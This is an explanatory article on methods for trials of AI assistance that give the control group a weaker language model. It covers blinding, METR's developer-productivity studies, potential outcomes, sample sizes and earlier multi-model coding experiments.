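# Older and weaker language models as the control in trials of AI assistance

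## Why some trials give the control group a weaker model

Researchers test AI assistance much as they test a drug. They give it to some people and not to others, and measure its effect as the difference between the two groups' results. In most of these trials, the people who go without have no language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In some, everybody has a model, but one group's is older, smaller or less capable than the other's.

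Suppose an insurer wants to know how much a newly released model helps its claims staff. It randomly assigns half the staff to work through a batch of claims with the model and half to work through the same batch without it. The work takes ten hours without the model and six with it. The insurer then repeats the trial, but gives the control group the model it bought last year, and that group takes seven hours. The new model's measured saving falls from four hours to one, although the model and the task are the same.

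This is a randomised trial because chance decides who gets which tool, so on average the two groups should differ only in their tools. Researchers compare the treated group's results with those of the control group. The insurer's first version has a no-AI control, and its second has a weaker-model control. The four hours are the new model's total effect, the difference between having it and having no model. The one hour is its incremental effect, the difference between having it and having a weaker model.

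Some trials give the control group a weaker model, even though this measures a smaller effect than a comparison with no AI, partly because of what participants know about the help they are getting.

### Hiding which model people have

A drug trial usually gives its control group a dummy pill so that patients do not know whether they have the real one. This is called blinding, and it guards against expectancy effects, which are changes in behaviour or results caused by what participants believe about the help they were given. A worker who thinks she has a brilliant AI assistant may attempt more or check less, while one who knows he is in the control group may not bother. These reactions affect the measured difference between the groups but are not evidence of how good the model is.

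Chatbot trials have no placebo, because people can tell whether something on the screen is writing back to them. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists who had run or were running uplift studies, which are trials (usually randomised) of how far access to an AI system changes what people can do. They report that blinding participants to AI is often infeasible because the interaction is open, conversational and central to the task. Researchers can still keep graders from knowing who had AI, which addresses biased marking but does not change participants' expectations.

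How much this matters depends on who wants the result. Paskov and colleagues note that a researcher can treat expectation-driven behaviour as a distortion to control for or as part of realistic AI use. An employer whose staff will always know they have AI can reasonably leave it in, but someone who wants to know what the model itself contributes needs to control for it.

Hiding which chatbot a person has is much easier. Researchers at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, did so in a trial that ran from 30 August to 30 November 2024. They had built CNS-Obsidian, which handles images and text, by further training an existing model on material from 23,984 neurosurgery journal articles. After seeing a patient, a clinician could open a chat window, submit the scans with a one-line summary, and get back a list of possible diagnoses. For each case, software randomly chose either CNS-Obsidian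 or OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o to write the list. The clinician rated the answer with a thumbs up or down without knowing which model had written it.

Clinicians used the tool in only 70 of 959 consultations. They gave a thumbs up to 13 of the 32 answers from CNS-Obsidian and 22 of the 38 from GPT-4o. The correct diagnosis appeared in 19 of CNS-Obsidian's 32 lists of diagnoses and 25 of GPT-4o's 38. GPT-4o did better on both measures, but with so few cases, chance could easily have produced either difference (p = 0.23 and p = 0.63).

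This trial compared a specialised model with a general one, rather than a new model with an old one, partly to find out whether the specialised model could do as well. Hiding the source of each answer would also be useful in trials that compare new and old models, because clinicians cannot favour a famous model if they do not know which answers it wrote. No group worked without a model, so the ratings cannot show whether either model improved on what the clinicians would have concluded alone.

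Participants blinded in this way can still work out which model they have. The researchers noticed that GPT-4o's lists were longer and less specific, and a clinician who used GPT-4o elsewhere might have recognised the style. A trial can easily check for this by asking participants at the end to guess which model they had.

People can also miss differences between AI systems that matter a great deal to their work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference (the statistics of working out what caused what) an AI coding agent and a dataset, and asked them to recommend a policy. On each of four analytical decisions and on the final recommendation, a coin flip that participants did not know about set which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Participants chose the option the agent favoured on 86% of the analytical decisions,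 where chance alone would give 50%. When they later justified their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Neither version of the agent was weaker, but because everyone had an AI, the researchers could vary it without the participants' knowledge.

### The trouble with taking AI away

The other reason not to use a no-AI control group is that people no longer want to be in one. The best record of this comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that evaluates AI systems and has twice tried to measure how AI affects experienced programmers.

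The first trial used AI tools from early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers, who completed 246 tasks in software projects on which they had an average of five years' experience. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, so the same people supplied both sides of the comparison. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed. Asking people how much AI helps them is therefore a poor substitute for a trial, which is a problem because this kind of trial later became very hard to run.

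METR began the second study in August 2025 with newer tools and a larger group of 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they no longer trusted the study's results. More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Participants chose and submitted their own tasks before random assignment, and 30% to 50% of the developers surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand.

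When developers keep the tasks where AI helps most out of a study, the measured saving is too small. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take ten hours each by hand and nine hours each with AI, and the tenth takes twenty hours by hand and two with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 83, a saving of about 25%. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the saving is 10%.

METR (2026) published the estimates anyway. A minus sign means that tasks went faster with AI.

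| Developers | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, second study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second study | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so on their own they do not rule out that AI made no difference. METR thinks it likely that developers were getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, and that its figures understate the benefit, because the keenest users and the most suitable tasks were missing from the data. It calls the data only very weak evidence about the size of the change.

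The trial had other problems besides the missing tasks. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers pickier. Some were less likely to finish a task once random assignment had ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who worked on something else while an AI agent ran found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken. Some also said that the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions. If it did, the hours are not directly comparable.

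The February post lists six ways forward:

- shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people comply;
- observational data, from public statistics on code to transcripts of developers working with AI;
- questionnaires with more carefully chosen questions, alongside studies of how people use their time;
- experiments in which METR sets the task and developers do it with or without AI;
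- tests of what AI agents can do on their own;
- randomising whole developers, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing.

The list does not include a weaker-model control. Experiments with set tasks and experiments that randomise by developer both keep a group without AI, and METR acknowledges that randomising by developer would worsen the problem of who agrees to take part.

METR later tried several of these alternatives, and they show what is lost without a trial. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, asking how much more value they created with AI rather than how much faster they worked. The two can differ because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. But the answers are still self-reports, and developers in the 2025 study had been wrong about even the direction of the effect.

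In July 2026, Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, remarked that developers' preference for AI had ruled out a randomised trial of its benefit, and used code output to estimate the benefit instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and nothing else sped up, a standard economic model implies that a researcher's total output rose by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. But the extra lines of code may be worth less than the earlier ones. In a version of the model where AI speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code, Kwa gets a factor of 2.33 to 2.66. That falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 if AI-assisted code is as verbose as a rough estimate from METR's first trial suggests. A randomised trial with a good outcome measure would need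 far fewer of these assumptions.

By November METR had found a trial that people could take part in without giving up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Participants were randomly assigned to work with Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

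After the February post, the study design changed to a single set task, so participants could no longer hold back the jobs they dreaded doing by hand. The control group also used an older model, so nobody had to work by hand. The 1.8 is therefore the effect of using the newer model instead of the older one, on a single kind of task. It does not measure how long the task would take a person with no AI, which the two earlier studies were designed to estimate.

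Giving the control group a weaker model probably reduces refusals without eliminating them. A developer who might be assigned last year's model has less to lose than one who might be assigned no model at all. But if the new model is nearly twice as fast, some developers will still mind going without it, and in a study where they choose their own tasks, they would have the same motive to hold some tasks back.

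Giving the control group a weaker model may also reduce cheating. One specialist whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected cheating to be a particular problem when the control group has only the internet, because a patient in a drug trial probably cannot get hold of the drug, but anybody online can open a chatbot. Participants who already have a decent model have less reason to look for another, although they could still find one just as easily.

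### Two reasons for one design

Researchers who choose a weaker-model control may be after either of two things, and the choice of model depends on which.

One reason to give the control group a weaker model is to isolate the effect of the difference between the models. When both groups have a chatbot, both have the same novelty, the same interface and the same habit of asking before thinking. If participants also don't know which model they have, the two groups' expectations should be about equal. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether anyone still uses the weaker model, provided that it isn't so bad that participants can tell which one they have.

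The other reason is to help someone who already has a model decide whether to upgrade. The insurer with last year's model needs to know whether one hour per batch is worth the price of the new one. The four hours are of little use to it, because it isn't choosing between the new model and nothing. For this purpose, the control has to be the model people actually have, used the way they use it, and the result becomes less useful as that model ages.

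People in a no-AI control group still use some technology. An interviewee of Paskov and colleagues gave the example of studies of Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Programmers already had editors that completed code before Copilot existed. The people in these control groups are changing too. In a comment that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, one of the researchers behind METR's 2025 study said that long experience with AI might make programmers worse at working without it. The measured speed-up would then rise even if the AI had not improved, because the control group had got worse. Programmers who have not worked unaided for a year are a poor substitute for the programmers of 2021, and a worse one for colleagues who don't intend to give up AI.

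The two purposes can also conflict. Suppose the insurer is buying the new model as part of a new program that opens files and works through a batch of claims unattended. A trial that tested both models in the same plain chat window would isolate the difference between the models, but it could badly underestimate the upgrade's value.

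## What the comparison measures, and what it leaves out

The insurer's averages of ten hours without a model, seven with last year's model and six with the new one come from different groups of people. Statisticians define what a trial estimates in terms of potential outcomes, which are the results a single person would get under each condition, whether or not anyone observes them.

Write Y(0) for the time one person would take with no model, Y(W) for the time with the weaker model and Y(S) for the time with the stronger one. The total effect of the stronger model is Y(S) − Y(0), and its incremental effect is Y(S) − Y(W). The weaker model has a total effect too, Y(W) − Y(0), and the three fit together:

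Y(S) − Y(0) = [Y(W) − Y(0)] + [Y(S) − Y(W)]

The total effect of the stronger model equals the total effect of the weaker one plus the increment. Of the four hours the insurer saves, three come from last year's model and one comes from the upgrade.

Each person can do a batch of claims for the first time only once, so researchers see at most one of the three outcomes per person. Random assignment solves this for averages, because each group's average estimates what the other group would have averaged with the other tool. A trial of two models therefore estimates the average of Y(S) − Y(W), the last term in the equation. It gives no information about Y(0), because nobody worked without a model.

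The table shows how much can hide behind that missing number. Times are in hours, and a minus sign means time saved.

| Case | No model | Weaker model | Stronger model | Total effect of stronger | Incremental effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer | 10 | 7 | 6 | −4 | −1 |
| Both models help equally | 10 | 5 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Both models harm | 10 | 13 | 12 | +2 | −1 |
| Only the weaker model harms | 10 | 12 | 9 | −1 | −3 |

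When both models halve the time, a two-model trial shows no difference between them, and a careless reader could conclude that AI is no use for claims. When both slow people down, the trial shows the same one-hour gain as the insurer's did. An employer already using the weaker model would then benefit from upgrading, but would benefit more from dropping AI for this task. Such a slowdown is plausible, since METR's first trial found that early-2025 tools slowed experienced developers down.

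### What the two groups share

The researcher loses Y(0) but gets two groups that are alike in many other ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such trials, advises giving both groups the same interface, with a placeholder in place of the AI for the control group. When both groups use a model, they can use the same chat window.

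Morale should also differ less between the groups if nobody knows which model they have. A control group with no AI may become discouraged, which makes the AI look better than it is, or work harder to prove it can manage without AI, which makes the AI look worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists both as threats, along with the excitement of a new tool, which can last until after a short study has ended and then wear off.

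It is less clear how much such reactions change results. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse. They used it once as a plain mouse, once believing that predictive AI was steadying the cursor, and once believing that AI was adjusting it to their pulse and sweat. They expected to do better with the supposed AI, but their speed, accuracy, and ratings of workload and usability didn't change. Clicking on targets involves few of the choices that matter in office work, such as how much to attempt and how much to check. The study was also too small to detect subtle effects.

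A model's label may affect people's opinions of it. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) offered people a choice between a model with five stars for performance and one with three, but both were GPT-4o mini. Among the 173 participants who also saw energy labels, the 68 who picked the greener three-star model were less satisfied than the rest and rated its quality lower, although they sent about as many prompts. Participants chose their own label, so people who prefer a greener model may simply be harder to please. Even so, researchers who tell a control group that it has last year's model should expect the group's ratings of that model to partly reflect the label.

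### What still differs between them

Two models usually differ in more than the quality of their answers. A buyer who upgrades gets most of the other differences too, so they matter to the buyer, but a trial of answer quality alone has to remove or at least measure them.

A difference in speed between two models can bias a comparison in either direction. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people the same model, GPT-4o, and randomly assigned each person to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a reply to begin. Those who waited two seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than the others did. Participants often took a delay as a sign of deliberation. The wait had little effect on how they prompted, edited and copied text. So if the stronger model pauses to reason before it answers, the pause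 itself could raise its ratings. If the trial measures how long people take, the pause counts against the stronger model, since an extra 18 seconds on each of 30 prompts adds nine minutes. Tan and colleagues controlled the delay by having their software hold back each reply, and researchers comparing two models could slow the faster one in the same way.

Refusals are harder to equalise. A person whose model refuses a request has to reword it, give up or do that step by hand. If the stronger model has tighter safeguards, a trial may understate how much it could help. If the older model refuses harmless requests, part of the measured gain will come from fewer refusals rather than better answers. Researchers can count refusals in the chat logs, but they shouldn't drop the tasks on which a model refused, because the two models will refuse different tasks and those left in each group would no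 longer be comparable. It is safer to find out in a pilot which tasks trigger refusals and choose others.

Style matters most when people grade the work, because a longer, more polished answer can score higher without being more correct. This can happen even when graders don't know which group produced the work, so it helps to include some questions with a known right answer and to check whether longer answers score higher regardless of content.

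If the provider caps use of the stronger model, some participants will reach the cap partway through and either wait or open another chatbot. Both make the groups look more alike. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends logging what people actually used and deciding in advance what counts as compliance, such as using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. The main analysis should still compare all participants by the model they were assigned. People who stick with their assigned model may differ from those who don't, so comparing only those who complied would undo the randomisation.

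Familiarity usually favours the older model. Participants may have spent months learning what it is good at, and their habits may not suit its successor. Researchers can ask about past use before assigning models, balance the groups on the answers, and give participants time to practise. They can also check whether the gap between the groups grows during the study, but measuring how much of a better model's benefit depends on users adapting needs a separate experiment. Both models should be snapshots, dated versions that the provider does not change, because otherwise one group's model may improve partway through the study.

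### Asking people which model they had

Any of these differences can reveal to participants which model they are using. The usual check is to ask participants which group they think they were in, though *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* notes that most trials never measure how well their blinding worked.

*Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (Lensen, Afroz and colleagues, 2026) shows how to ask participants which treatment they think they had, and what can go wrong. The study surveyed 278 women in two trials of a procedure that scratches the lining of the womb to try to make pregnancy more likely. Half had the real procedure and half had a sham. Of those who had the real one, 64% guessed correctly, 13% guessed wrongly and the rest didn't know. Of those who had the sham, 52% guessed correctly and 29% guessed wrongly.

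Bang's blinding index is the share of people in a group who guess their treatment correctly minus the share who guess wrong. It is 0 if people guess at random and 1 if everyone guesses correctly. Here it was 0.51 for the real procedure and 0.23 for the sham, so many women had worked out which one they received. The real procedure hurt more, and greater pain was associated with guessing correctly.

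Trials should calculate the index for both groups. Suppose 60% of people with the stronger model guess that they have it, and 40% guess that they have the weaker one. Their index is 0.2, which suggests that some of them could tell which model they had. But if 55% of people with the weaker model also guess that they have the stronger one, most participants are just optimistic.

When people are asked to guess their group can also affect their answers. Lensen and colleagues randomly assigned the women to guess either early or at the end, when they knew whether they were pregnant. Among those in the real-procedure group who guessed at the end, all nine who were pregnant guessed correctly, compared with 29 of the 57 who weren't. The women were probably inferring their group from the result, even though neither trial found evidence that scratching affects pregnancy. In the same way, people whose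 work went well might assume they had been given the better model.

Researchers running an AI trial should therefore ask participants early, perhaps after a practice task, which model they think they have and why. "I recognised the formatting" suggests that blinding failed for a reason unrelated to the model's quality. "The answers were good" is harder to interpret, because if the stronger model does help, participants can recognise it by its better answers. Correct guesses made for that reason don't show that expectations caused the result, but they do mean that expectations may have added to it.

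### When the trial finds no difference

If a two-model trial finds no difference, both models may help equally, or neither may help. Or the stronger model may be better, but the trial used a task that doesn't show the difference.

Clinical researchers know this problem well, because they often compare a new drug with an existing one instead of a placebo. The standard reference on it is *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration shares with regulators in Europe and Japan. Its central idea is assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial that finds a real difference has shown that it had this ability, but one that finds no difference hasn't shown this and might have missed a difference that was there.

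The FDA lists factors that obscure differences between treatments, and most have a counterpart in AI trials. Participants may ignore the chatbot or use a different one, just as patients may skip their pills or take other medicine. Some experts would have done the task well without help, much as some patients would have recovered without treatment. Graders who know that everybody had AI could count borderline work as successful, as assessors may do with borderline cases when they know that everybody received an active drug.

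Tasks that are too easy are a particular problem when everyone has AI. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a field experiment in which both groups had the same AI assistant and only their training differed. On one writing task, 68% of the scores were 20 out of 20, so neither better training nor a better model could have raised them.

Piloting can help set a task's difficulty, but only if it includes the right people. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), which compared people with and without an AI assistant, piloted three versions of a task to make sure that less-educated participants would find it challenging but could complete it unaided. That is sensible when the control group has no AI. In a trial comparing two models, a task pitched at unaided people may be far too easy for both groups, so the pilot needs to include people using the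 weaker model.

Finding no significant difference between two models also doesn't show that they are equally good. In the neurosurgery trial at NYU Langone, a rough 95% interval for the difference in correct diagnoses runs from 29 percentage points in favor of GPT-4o to 16 points in favor of CNS-Obsidian. That range is consistent with either model being substantially better, or with no difference between them.

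Researchers can use a non-inferiority trial to show that a cheaper model is good enough. The trial tries to rule out that the cheaper model is worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. The FDA says the margin can't exceed the smallest benefit that the existing drug reliably has over a placebo. Suppose last year's model reliably saves an insurer at least two hours per batch. If a trial shows that a cheaper model is at most an hour slower, the cheaper model still saves at least an hour.

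But the two hours have to come from earlier trials with a no-AI control, under similar conditions. That is hard even in medicine, where drugs that work for depression or seasonal allergies often fail to beat a placebo in well-run trials. It is probably harder for a language model, which may go out of use before anyone has tested it twice on the same task.

### What a third group adds

The more direct solution is to run one trial with three conditions: no model, the weaker model and the stronger model. Comparing the weaker model with no model tests whether the trial can detect help. The trial also measures both the stronger model's total effect and its gain over the weaker model.

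| Weaker model against none | Stronger model against weaker | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | Faster | Both models help, and the upgrade adds to it |
| Faster | No clear difference | The task can register help, but the upgrade adds little, or the task has no room left for it |
| No clear difference | Faster | The stronger model helps more than the weaker one, whose own benefit is uncertain |
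| No clear difference | No clear difference | Check the stronger model against none; if that is unclear too, the trial may be unable to detect help |
| Slower | Faster | The upgrade repairs some or all of the harm |

If the weaker model already brings nearly everyone to a perfect score, the trial will easily detect its advantage over no model but will be unable to detect a better model's advantage over it. Including a third group with no model shows that the trial can detect a difference at the bottom of the scale. Its ability to detect one at the top depends on how many people with the weaker model still have room to improve.

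A third group that works without AI also brings back the problem of people who refuse to do so. The FDA points out that the placebo group can be smaller than the others, which makes a trial more acceptable because fewer people get the placebo. It also suggests having a placebo group only for a short period at the start. In an AI trial, some participants could do the first task unaided and get a model for the rest.

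Researchers could also randomly withdraw a model from some of the people who already use it. The FDA warns that stopping a drug can itself make patients worse, so that the drug looks as if it still works when it doesn't. Withdrawing a model poses the same problem when people are out of practice at working alone, because losing it may hurt their work more than gaining it helped.

### How many people it takes

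Increments are usually smaller than total effects, and small differences need large trials. The usual approximation for the number of people in each of two equal groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Here δ is the difference the researchers want to detect and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which finds a difference one time in twenty when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

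Researchers often analyse the logarithm of task time, because a percentage saving then becomes a fixed difference. Suppose the standard deviation of log time is 0.6, so that about two-thirds of people take between 0.55 and 1.8 times as long as the typical person. A 30% saving multiplies time by 0.70, which is a difference of 0.357 in logs, and a trial needs about 45 people per group to detect it. An 8% saving is a difference of 0.083, and detecting it takes about 810 people per group. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so a trial needs 18 times as many people to detect an effect about a quarter as large.

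| Time saving | People per group, 5% test | People per group, 0.5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 17 | 28 |
| 30% | 45 | 76 |
| 15% | 214 | 363 |
| 8% | about 810 | about 1,380 |

The last column uses the stricter threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about the effects of AI. The top row corresponds to a speed-up of 1.8 times, the size METR found between Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. A weaker-model trial can therefore be small if the gap between the models is big enough. The bottom row is closer to the effect of a year of progress in multi-model trials, which assign participants at random among many models. A trial with 45 people per group would have about a one-in-ten chance of detecting an effect that small.

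The FDA goes further, saying that the expected difference between two drugs is always smaller than the difference between the new drug and a placebo. This is true if the existing drug works, but not in the last row of the table of potential outcomes, where the weaker model does harm and the increment is three times the total effect.

Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by measuring each person on a similar task beforehand and adjusting for the result. This removes the variation that the earlier score predicts. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, the number needed per group falls from about 810 to about 415. Having each person work with both models can reduce the number even more, provided that what they learn from one doesn't carry over to the other.

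A third group, working without a model, can be much smaller than the other two. With about 810 people on each model, adding 23 people without one would give an 80% chance of detecting a 30% saving from the weaker model. That would be enough to show that a model's help has a detectable effect on the task, but not to measure the size of the effect. If the estimated saving were exactly 30%, its 95% interval would run from about 10% to 45%.

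### When increments add up

Suppose one trial compares an old model with no model, and a later trial compares a new model with the old one. Adding the two results gives the new model's total effect only if the people and the work were nearly the same in both trials, because the potential-outcomes equation behind the addition describes the same people doing the same work.

The results of two trials can be combined through a shared model only if both trials use the same version of that model with the same settings. The trials must also match in their tasks, their measure of success and their participants, including how practised the participants are at working with and without AI.

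If two trials recruit different kinds of participants, adding their savings together can give a total that fits neither group. For example, novices might take 20 hours unaided, 10 with the old model and 9.5 with the new one, while experts take 10, 9 and 6. A trial comparing the old model with no AI among novices would find a saving of 10 hours, and a trial comparing the new model with the old one among experts would find a saving of 3. The total is 13 hours, but compared with working unaided, the new model saves novices 10.5 hours and experts only 4.

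Even when the trials match, their percentage savings don't add. A 30% saving followed by an 8% saving leaves 0.70 × 0.92, or 64%, of the original time, which is a saving of 36% rather than 38%. Adding the two changes in log time gives the combined effect, and if the estimates are independent, their variances add too. If the first trial had 45 people per group and the second about 810, the 95% interval for the combined saving would run from about 17% to 50%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the smaller trial, so enlarging the other trial would hardly narrow the interval.

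In a long chain of trials, a bias that runs in the same direction every time is a worse problem than random error, which partly cancels out. If five yearly trials each overstated the benefit of upgrading by two percentage points, perhaps because participants were excited about the newest model, the chain would overstate the total benefit by nearly ten points.

The FDA cautions that comparisons across studies aren't reliable because conditions may have been quite different. For example, combining the 19% slowdown from METR's first trial with Fable 5's 1.8-fold speed-up over Opus 4.6 suggests that people with Fable 5 need about a third less time than people with no AI. But the first trial used early-2025 tools, which did not include Opus 4.6, and neither trial compared those tools with it. The tasks also differed, since one trial used developers' own tasks and the other gave everyone the same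 one.

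## Experiments with a few models in coding, writing and forecasting

Between 2022 and 2025, several research groups gave different people different language models for the same task. Those models are now much weaker than the ones people use, so the effect sizes are only of historical interest. But some of the experiments also had people working without AI, so they measure both the total effect of using a model rather than no AI and the incremental effect of using one model rather than another on the same work.

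### Programmers with different models

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, built a website where people solve Python problems in a code editor. They randomly assigned each participant to work without AI or with one combination of tool and model. The tools were autocomplete, which shows suggested code in grey when a person stops typing for two seconds, and a chat window beside the editor. Each tool ran on versions of three models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and two sizes of the open model CodeLlama, 7b and 34b.

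Most participants were computer science students, and about two-thirds used AI for coding at least once a week. After a practice problem, each had 35 minutes to solve as many problems as possible from one of five sets, drawn from a pool of 17 problems. Some required writing short algorithms, like those in job interviews. Others involved reshaping a table of data, or completing and changing existing code. The models received a problem only if the participant typed it in. The site blocked pasting text from elsewhere, which made it awkward, though not impossible, to copy answers from another chatbot.

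The researchers planned for 50 people per group but got 25 to 35 in most groups and 39 in the group without AI, so they combined the autocomplete and chat groups for each model. A minus sign means time saved.

| Model | Average time per task | Change from no AI | Rough 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 seconds | | |
| CodeLlama-7b | 410 seconds | +10 | |
| CodeLlama-34b | 336 seconds | −64 | −145 to +15 |
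| GPT-3.5 | 322 seconds | −78 | −150 to −5 |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | 340 seconds | −60 | −130 to +10 |

The intervals are calculated from the p-values that Mozannar and colleagues give for three of the models. They may be a little too wide, because the p-values are corrected for multiple tests. Only GPT-3.5's saving is clearly different from zero.

The time GPT-3.5 saved depends heavily on the comparison. It saved 78 seconds per task compared with no AI, 88 compared with CodeLlama-7b, and only 14 compared with CodeLlama-34b. People with CodeLlama-7b were slightly slower than people with no AI. That difference could easily be chance, but without the no-AI group, readers would probably have assumed that GPT-3.5 saved more than 88 seconds per task over working without AI.

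GPT-4o appears to have helped slightly less than GPT-3.5, but the comparison is not fair. The first version of the study had 213 participants and no GPT-4o group. After OpenAI released GPT-4o, the researchers added 30 people, gave them all the new model, and compared them with the existing participants, so assignment to GPT-4o was not random. The newcomers may have been better or worse programmers, or may have had more practice with AI by then. GPT-4o's figure also covers only chat, while GPT-3.5's includes autocomplete. The researchers found no significant difference in time between the GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 chat groups.

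When a new model comes out, researchers may want to add a group to an old trial because the control group's results already exist. Recruiting a few new participants without AI alongside the GPT-4o group would have shown whether the old control group was still a fair comparison.

No group with AI completed significantly more tasks than the group without it. Participants across the study completed an average of 3.6 tasks. Among those using the three original models, people with GPT-3.5 completed the most tasks and people with CodeLlama-7b the fewest. The researchers suspect that 35 minutes was too short for a difference to show. The number of completed tasks is also a coarse measure when most people finish three or four.

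### Do benchmark scores predict the benefit?

A trial costs far more than a benchmark, so benchmark scores would be a convenient substitute if they predicted how much a model helps people. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether they do, using HumanEval, a standard test in which a model writes short programs by itself and automatic checks mark them.

| Chat models compared | Difference in HumanEval score | Time saved by participants | 95% interval |
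|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34b against CodeLlama-7b | 19% higher | 22.8% | 2.8% to 38.7% |
| GPT-3.5 against CodeLlama-34b | 85% higher | 8.3% | −11.2% to 24.6% |

The better-scoring model saved time in both comparisons, but the saving was smaller where the gap in scores was much larger. The researchers suggest that beyond a certain point, higher scores may make little practical difference.

That may be right, but the intervals are too wide to settle it. If CodeLlama-34b's real advantage over CodeLlama-7b were about 3%, near the bottom of its interval, a proportional advantage for GPT-3.5 would be about 13%, well inside the interval for GPT-3.5. A trial with groups of this size could reliably detect only savings of about a quarter or more, so trials that spread people across many models, such as Merali's with translators and consultants, are better suited to tracing the relationship.

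The type of problem may also explain part of the mismatch. Participants with AI spent 26.3% less time than those without on data problems and 17.1% less on editing existing code, but 11.4% more on algorithms. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive. HumanEval consists of algorithm problems, and the researchers took most of their algorithm problems from it. The benchmark therefore tested the models on the kind of work where they helped participants least. With the same models and participants, a trial might have found a large benefit if it used only data problems, or harm if it used only algorithm problems.

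### What programmers preferred

Companies that sell coding assistants often can't measure how long a task would have taken with another model, but they can easily count the suggestions people accept. Mozannar and colleagues found that this count was a poor measure of the time saved.

| Model | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
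| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

People worked faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b, but they liked the larger model less by all three measures. The differences in acceptance (p = 0.19) and copying could be due to chance. Even so, a reader could not tell from the table that people worked faster with the larger model.

Participants' comments suggest two reasons. More than half of those who commented on CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete said it missed the context of their code, compared with about 30% for each of the other models. Its chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models' replies, and drew the most complaints about waiting. Tan and colleagues found that people rated slower answers as more thoughtful, but programmers working against a clock may not.

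Whether programmers kept a suggestion was more informative than whether they accepted it, because they often accept one just to read it properly and then delete it. The researchers checked whether accepted code was still there, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b stayed unchanged more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the differences in task completion time.

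Nobody can now repeat this trial exactly. The autocomplete used base CodeLlama models, which the researchers ran through a service that has since dropped them. CodeLlama's weights are public, so another team could run those models itself, but only GPT-3.5's provider can run GPT-3.5.

### A new tool with a similar model

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) varied the program around the model instead of the model itself. In April and May 2025, 20 students who regularly used Copilot worked for 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, a coding agent that opens files, runs code and fixes its own errors without asking at each step. None of the students had used an agent before. Each worked on the same type of problem with both tools, in randomised order.

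The students solved 25% of the problems with Copilot and 60% with the agent (p = 0.02). Each student attempted one problem with each tool, so these rates correspond to 5 and 12 correct solutions. The agent always ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, while Copilot users could choose between that and three other models that the researchers considered about as good. The Copilot condition is therefore not strictly a weaker-model control. This study mainly varied the program, whereas RealHumanEval varied the model and kept the program the same.

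Much of the agent's advantage seems to have come from setting up software. Before students could run any code, they needed the right version of Python and various add-ons. The agent installed these itself, while students using Copilot had to do it by hand, and one reported spending about eight minutes on it, a fifth of the session. A better model in the same chat window would have given better installation instructions, but the student would still have had to carry them out.

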